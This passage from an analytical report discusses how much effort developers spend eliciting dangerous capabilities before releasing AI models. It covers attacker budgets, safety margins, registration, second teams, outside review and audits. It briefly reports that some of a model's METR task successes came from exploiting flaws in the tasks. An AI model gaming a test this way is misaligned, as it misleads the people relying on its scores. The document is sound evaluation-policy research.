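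The sample plan provides more computation than the group has but much less skilled work. Its maximum of 600 hours equals seven and a half weeks of the two builders' time. To match the builders' 1,040 hours, the plan's four testers would have to work full-time for six and a half weeks. If the release were three weeks away, the developer would need nine testers. Even that might not be equivalent, because nine people working for three weeks will duplicate some of one another's work and have less time to learn from successive failures than two people working for 13 weeks.

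The last row uses the price in Wei and colleagues' experiment, up to $4.50 per hour of chip time. At that price, $50,000 would pay for almost 1,600 training runs of the same length. A bigger model needs many chips at once, so the money would pay for much fewer runs, but a limit of three would still be hard to defend for a model with public weights.

This budget matches the resources of one group. If the developer expects ten such groups, their combined budget is 10,400 hours and $2 million for preparation. A developer without those resources could test at the level of one group and say so, but it should not then claim to have matched attackers in general.

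The figure for skilled work also assumes that attackers have to do the work themselves. According to OpenAI, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. An attacker with such a model can buy work that used to require skilled staff. The test team should therefore have an eliciting agent at least as capable as any that attackers could use. Developers have an advantage because they often have stronger models in-house than anyone can buy.

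### Leaving room for better techniques

A budget that matches today's attackers will soon be too small, because people keep finding better prompts and scaffolds after a model's release. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers add a buffer, give each result a limited period of validity, or both. Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies state a margin and justify its size with a forecast, or explain how they factor later improvements into their tests, and no company scored above 50%.

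One option is to apply the margin to the score. Suppose the capability threshold is a 20% success rate, and the developer expects better techniques to add ten percentage points over the next year. The developer would then act if the model's current success rate could be as high as 10%.

A safety margin makes a small test set much less useful. With only 40 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 10% has an 8% chance of solving no more than one. To keep the risk of false reassurance below 5%, the developer would therefore have to treat any model that solved even one task as over the threshold. With 200 tasks, it could allow up to 12 successes.

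The forecast may also be wrong. Turtayev and colleagues gained 53 points in a matter of weeks, so a ten-point margin could disappear quickly.

The other option is to build the margin into the effort budget by giving the test team several times the resources attackers can afford today. This costs more, but the developer measures what the model does with the extra resources instead of guessing. It works best for tokens and training, which attackers will be able to buy more of later. It does little to account for techniques nobody has thought of yet, so a careful plan would use both kinds of margin.

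### When a budget expires

Falling token prices also make an effort budget outdated. If the price of a token halves every six months, the criminal group's $2,000 per target will buy twice as many tokens in half a year and four times as many in a year. A test that matched the group's token budget on the day of release would cover only a quarter of that budget a year later.

If the team tests with m times as many tokens as attackers can afford now, and the price halves every h months, the result stays ahead of them for

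t = h × log₂ m

months. The sample plan allows $8,000 per task, four times the group's $2,000, so with a halving time of six months its lead would last a year. A tenfold margin would last about 20 months. Better techniques shorten these periods. If they also halved the number of tokens needed for the same result every 12 months, the group's effective budget would double every four months, and the fourfold lead would be gone after eight.

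The six-month halving time is an assumption that a developer would have to replace with current figures. But Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the 12 company frameworks included little or nothing about monitoring changes outside the model, such as attackers' abilities or the falling cost of elicitation. Meta did at least acknowledge in its framework that money may become less of a barrier to misuse.

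A developer sets the price of using a model that runs on its own servers. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment after a significant change in how people can use a model, such as fine-tuning access or the release of weights. A large price cut should count as well. If a company halves its price, an attacker can make twice as many attempts for the same money, even though the model hasn't changed.

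A plan can handle all this by giving the result an expiry date and listing a few events that would bring it forward. The sample plan's assumptions already include a six-month limit and a better scaffold, and the team could add a halving of the price and the launch of a fine-tuning service. Once the result lapsed, the developer would have to retest the model or treat it as over the threshold. If the model's weights are public, a lapsed result can only serve as a warning to strengthen defences, so the original test has to cover a much longer period.

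## Whether registered budgets reduce under-elicitation or excuse it

A developer that has decided how much effort a test needs can register that figure or keep it private. Registering it might make testers work harder than they otherwise would, but it might also let the developer present a weak test as a careful one.

### How a budget could help

Suppose a model has failed every development task after 150 hours of work, and its release is two weeks away. Without a registered budget, the team can stop and report that it did not find the capability, and readers will never learn that the team had meant to do more. The sample cyber plan sets a minimum of 400 hours, so under that plan the team would have to keep going or give up the claim.

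The registered minimum also strengthens testers' position within the company. Testers who want two more weeks because the logs look promising normally have to ask managers for a favour, but with a registered minimum they can ask managers to keep a public promise.

Registered budgets also help auditors. If a company promises 400 hours and a certain amount of computation, an auditor can check the timesheets and bills, whereas the auditor can only offer an opinion on whether a company delivered "thorough elicitation". Publishing the budgets would also make companies easier to compare. A company that registered 60 hours for a biology test would have to justify the difference if its closest rival had registered 1,000.

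### How a budget could hurt

The developer usually sets the budget. It could register 60 hours, assign two new hires who spend the time rewording prompts, and truthfully announce that it had completed its preregistered elicitation programme. That sounds much better than "two beginners tried for four days", though both describe the same work. Even an honest team can do a milder version of this, like the AI agent that used up its budget of poems on instructions it had already tested.

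A minimum could also reduce the effort of developers who would have done more. Suppose five developers would spend 50, 100, 200, 600 and 1,000 hours if left alone, an average of 390. A 400-hour minimum raises the average to 560 if the two most diligent developers carry on as before. If they cut back to the minimum, the average is 400, about the same as with no rule. The shortest test becomes eight times as long, but the longest loses 600 hours. That would be a bad trade if the most diligent developer also had the most dangerous model.

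Researchers could test these predictions with password-locked models, whose hidden abilities they already know. They could randomly assign several dozen teams either to register a minimum number of hours or to do a thorough job by a deadline. A bonus for finding nothing would imitate a developer's incentive. The studies below offer only indirect evidence, since none compared testers who registered an elicitation budget with testers who did not.

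### What registration changed in medicine

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, two (8%) did. All of the later teams, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their trials before publication.

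Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, nearly half of the later trials might have looked like successes.

Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations. About 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo, so the later trials were not noticeably more likely to compare a new treatment with an effective older one. Drug companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the later trials, which should have made positive results more likely.

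But the registered trials all came after the unregistered ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed to the fall. Ordinary heart care was improving, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design cannot show that registration caused the fall.

Evidence from acupuncture research is less encouraging. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* compares registered and unregistered trials. Among the 169 trials that specified a main outcome, 52.7% of the registered ones and 55.9% of the unregistered ones reported a significant result, a difference that chance could easily explain. This comparison isn't conclusive either, because researchers who register may differ from those who don't.

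Even if registration caused the whole fall in positive results among heart trials, it probably did so by stopping researchers from choosing a flattering outcome. That supports registering a capability test's threshold and scoring rule. It supports registering an effort budget much less, because a budget has to make people search harder.

### When nobody enforces the plan

Registration also depends on someone comparing the plan with the result. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five had endorsed a standard that requires authors to report their planned outcomes and declare any changes.

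Of 67 trials, 58 broke the standard badly enough to need a correction letter because they left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. Across all the trials, researchers correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes, reported only 55% of their planned secondary ones, and added 365 undeclared outcomes.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. The *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. Checking a trial took one to seven hours, so a journal could have checked each one before publication for very little money.

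The team could catch these changes because it could read the plans in a protocol or public registry. Outsiders can't always read AI companies' plans. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, it asked what results would make OpenAI classify a model as highly capable in biology. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", but did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. The thresholds may be good, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept to them.

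METR suggests a compromise for developers that need to update their thresholds as new tests appear. Developers could revise the thresholds regularly and show each version to the public or outside reviewers before running any test that uses it. An effort budget could work the same way.

### How academics test AI models

Some under-elicitation has nothing to do with a company's wish to release a model. In *Frontier Lag* (posted May 2026, revised September 2026), Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 academic papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education.

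Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far each paper's best model trailed the strongest one available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. Most papers don't give a test date, so the researchers usually assumed one 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers in the analysis that did give a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

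The papers also said little about elicitation. The figures below come from the full texts that the audit could read.

| What the paper disclosed | Share of papers to which it applied |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Whether the model could use tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied to the model | 1.18% (36 of 3,052) |

The last figure rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3% for those published in 2026, which is still tiny.

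Gringras and Salahshoor also predicted that papers with negative conclusions about AI would test models further behind the best available, but they found no significant difference. This gives some reason to suspect cost, habit or slow publication more than a desire to make AI look weak, although their audit did not test those explanations. If testers are merely careless, requiring them to register a token budget and a list of tools might greatly reduce under-elicitation. It would help less with a developer that prefers a low score, since the developer could register a low budget.

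The audit covers academic papers, not dangerous capability tests, and nobody reran the experiments. Some researchers may have elicited their models well but failed to describe how. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore can't say how many conclusions would change with better models or settings.

### The developers' own record

Developers publish more about their dangerous capability tests than most academics do about theirs, but they still leave out a lot. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard.

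None of the three reports gave full details of its elicitation or stated concretely what results would have overturned its conclusions. For its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria. The Gemini report met no more than five for any test. Reed and colleagues chose companies for their relatively detailed reports, so the industry as a whole was probably worse. However, the companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues also sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing them.

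One of their examples shows how the choice of format can hide progress. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on virology questions with one correct answer each, and both scored 59%. When the test's creators later required the models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The creators published this recommended format only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But even with a bigger effort budget, testing in the easier format might never have revealed the difference.

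Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives several cases in which a different team or a different scoring rule produced a much higher result:

| Developer and test | Developer's reported score | Higher score | Source of the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench | 0.21 | 0.51 | METR's earlier test |
| Meta, one set of hacking tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers with better elicitation |
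| Google DeepMind, an AI research test | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | DeepMind's own recalculation, which allowed several attempts |

Stein-Perlman picked these cases because they were bad, so they don't show how common such gaps are. He also notes that Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its test could not support it.

The developers have answered some of these complaints. DeepMind corrected its score, and Anthropic said its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Anthropic also acknowledged that some of its earlier tests lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers, though it believed the resulting gap was small.

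After the outside review of its gpt-oss tests, OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven suggestions on elicitation. For example, it stated how much computation and expertise it assumed an attacker would have. OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations overall, while METR counted eight.

By 2026, OpenAI was asking for much of what its critics wanted. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" and asks for reports to include the turns, tokens, retries, time and cost that testers allowed. OpenAI also asks outside testers to run its models at least once in Codex, its own coding agent, so that they don't rely only on a bare-bones setup. OpenAI wrote this advice for outsiders, but a developer could easily apply all of it to its own reports.

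An effort budget in hours would have caught few of the problems in the table. DeepMind's score rose because the company changed how it counted attempts, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many hours its team spent.

### A floor without a ceiling

Registering only a minimum is one way to keep a budget from limiting a diligent team. The sample cyber plan also has a ceiling of 600 hours, which could force the team to stop while the model is still improving.

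In practice, the release date would often limit how much time goes into elicitation. Managers who know that 400 hours satisfies the plan may assign just enough people to reach it. The plan can counter this by making 400 hours necessary but not sufficient for a negative result. If the score is still rising when the team stops, the report would have to call it a lower bound. OpenAI recommends almost the same wording to outside testers whose scores are still improving at the largest budget they tried.

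Removing the ceiling also makes the cost unpredictable. A company that fears an open-ended test may register a lower floor, and the rule could then reduce the effort it was supposed to increase. Companies may more readily accept a high ceiling that the team can extend.

### Changes that can only raise the score

Testers could also agree to depart from their plan only in ways that give the model a better chance of succeeding, such as adding tokens, tools or retries. A developer that wanted a low score would then gain nothing by changing the plan.

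However, a plan can allow the team to help the model without requiring them to. The team could then notice that the model needs a better tool, decide not to build one and break no rule. To prevent this, the plan would have to require the team to fix known problems, as METR's 2024 guidelines do for spurious failures.

Testers also have trouble predicting which changes will help, as Seah and colleagues found with their step-by-step prompt. They can instead try both versions and keep the better one, as long as they use fresh tasks for the final score.

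Sometimes a score should be corrected downwards. When METR first scored GPT-5.4, it estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. People then read the runs and found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks. Without those successes, the estimate was about six hours. A rule that scores may only go up would have left METR with the higher figure.

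A workable rule would allow a lower score only under conditions registered in advance and would require the team to publish both scores, as the sample cyber plan does for cheating. Otherwise, decision-makers would soon learn to discount high scores, which is itself dangerous.

### A second team after the first one stops

METR's 2024 guidelines suggested having a second team try to raise the score. A plan can require this and give the second team the first team's agent and logs, and some extra time and money. If the second team quickly gets much more out of the model, the first team stopped too early. METR's RE-Bench result and the repeat of Meta's hacking tests were roughly this kind of check, though nobody had planned them as part of the developer's test.

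A second elicitation team can catch problems that a count of hours misses, such as junior staff or weak methods. But if the second team starts from the first team's scaffold, it may inherit its mistakes, and if it starts from scratch, it may spend most of its time rebuilding things that already work. A developer with enough money could assign two people to each approach.

The second team also needs a reason to succeed, because a contractor that hopes to be hired again may not want to embarrass its client. The developer could pay a bonus for each unused task that the second team's agent solves and the first team's doesn't. Paying a bonus whenever the second team scores higher would be riskier, since small differences are often luck. If two equally good agents each try a separate set of 40 tasks, with a true success rate of 20%, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of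 about nine percentage points.

Checking every test this way would be expensive, but random checks might be enough. Suppose an outside body randomly picks a third of a developer's tests for a second team to check, and announces each choice only after the first team has stopped. A developer that ran four weak tests would then have an 80% chance of having at least one of them checked. The first team also couldn't save its effort for the tests that would be checked, because it wouldn't know in advance which ones they were.

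A second team may still finish too late to affect the release, so the developer should state in the plan whether it will wait for that team's results.

### Comparing tests with what users achieve

Six months after a model's release, its developer could also look for the best results that users and researchers had obtained from it on similar tasks, and publish the difference between those results and its own. If users had beaten the developer's results by an average of 15 points over its last three tests, readers would have reason to suspect that the next score was also too low. The developer could raise its effort budget or its safety margin accordingly.

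Unlike the other safeguards, this one would show whether the budgets were big enough, but only after the model was in use. If the model's weights are public, the developer can use what it learns only to test the next model.

Criminals, whose results matter most, are also unlikely to share them, and the public version of a model may refuse the dangerous tasks that the developer tested without safeguards. Developers would mostly have to rely on harmless tasks that need similar skills, such as fixing software or solving hacking exercises. Even if the gap is small on those tasks, it might be large in biology.

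Users may also succeed because of a technique that nobody knew at the time of the test. To distinguish this from poor elicitation, the developer could rerun its old test using only the methods available on the original date. If the score still rises sharply, the first team missed something it could have found.

### Who approves the figure

If developers can't be trusted to set their own budgets, an outside reviewer could approve the budgets before testing starts. The reviewer would ask who will do the work, which methods they will use and how the budget compares with an attacker's resources. A developer who wanted to register 60 hours would have to persuade the reviewer that 60 was enough.

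Few companies had promised anything like this in the safety policies that Stelling and colleagues graded. None of the 12 scored above 25% for letting outsiders vet or contribute to its testing protocols.

METR's review of gpt-oss shows how a developer can restrict a reviewer. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR could suggest better training data, but a three-month search for better methods would have been out of scope. OpenAI also did not ask METR to judge whether its risk thresholds were justified or whether it should release the model.

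Outside approval can make a weak budget look better. A developer that says "an independent expert approved our plan" will sound more convincing than one that chose its own figure, even if the expert had only an afternoon to review the plan and no power to ask for a larger budget. The reviewer should therefore publish the budget it would have preferred and the limits on its review.

That requires reviewers to be free to publish, and often they aren't. In Stelling and colleagues' study, all 12 companies scored 0% on committing not to interfere with outside findings. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review of gpt-oss, as it did for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an early draft of OpenAI's paper from the gpt-oss review, though METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

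Readers also need to know who the reviewer is. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model.

### What outside testers can see

A reviewer who has only a document can't do much about bad elicitation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels of access for outside testers. The last column of the table applies these levels to an elicitation budget.

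| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | What a tester could probably check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | Whether better prompts or scaffolds raise the score |
| 2 | Some view of the model's internal workings | Substantial | Whether the developer's account of its tests holds up |
| 3 | Full access, including fine-tuning | Comprehensive | Whether further training reveals abilities that the developer missed |

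Charnock and colleagues suggest the first level for minor updates and the third for major advances over earlier models or when a release depends on the result. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, developers should give outside testers "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define exactly what that means. Charnock and colleagues think their levels match the standards the Code mentions.

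Time can be as scarce as access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Putting in 400 hours over five working days would take ten people working full-time. Either group could have found an obvious mistake in that time, but could hardly have served as a second team with a comparable budget.

Developers have real reasons to be cautious about giving access. A tester who can fine-tune a model or study its safeguards could leak trade secrets or help someone get around those safeguards, and supervising outside testers takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage these problems with temporary accounts, restricted interfaces and the kinds of confidentiality rules that other industries use.

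An auditor could check whether a developer spent its budget without access to the model, by inspecting timesheets, computing bills and a sample of logs. This makes spending the easiest part of a plan to enforce, which creates a temptation to check nothing else.

### Audits and fines

Some companies already had plans for outside audits. G42 promised annual audits of whether it was following its framework. Anthropic promised a review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes," in the policy that Stelling and colleagues graded, which Anthropic has since replaced. An auditor on those terms could confirm that a team had spent its 400 hours but would have no reason to ask whether 400 was a sensible figure.

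Starting in 2028, Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). A registered budget would make such an audit more useful if the auditor looked at elicitation at all. Without a registered budget, a company whose framework promises "appropriate" testing can argue that almost any testing was appropriate.

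Yearly audits are slow compared with AI releases, so an auditor may examine the test of a model that the company has already replaced. The prospect of an audit could still discourage a company from reporting hours it never worked or hiding failed runs.

Penalties for missing a registered budget need careful design, because companies can respond by registering smaller budgets. California can already fine large developers for violating their own frameworks. If a company expects to spend 600 hours on a test but could be fined for falling short, its lawyers will probably advise it to register 300. Stricter enforcement is likely to lower the figure further, unless someone outside the company has to approve it.

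A better rule would fine companies for false records and treat an honest shortfall as an inconclusive test. A company that registered 600 hours and completed 450 would have to either finish the work before reporting a negative result or treat the model as over the threshold. An ambitious budget would then carry little legal risk, though a company with a tight release schedule would still have a reason to register a small one.
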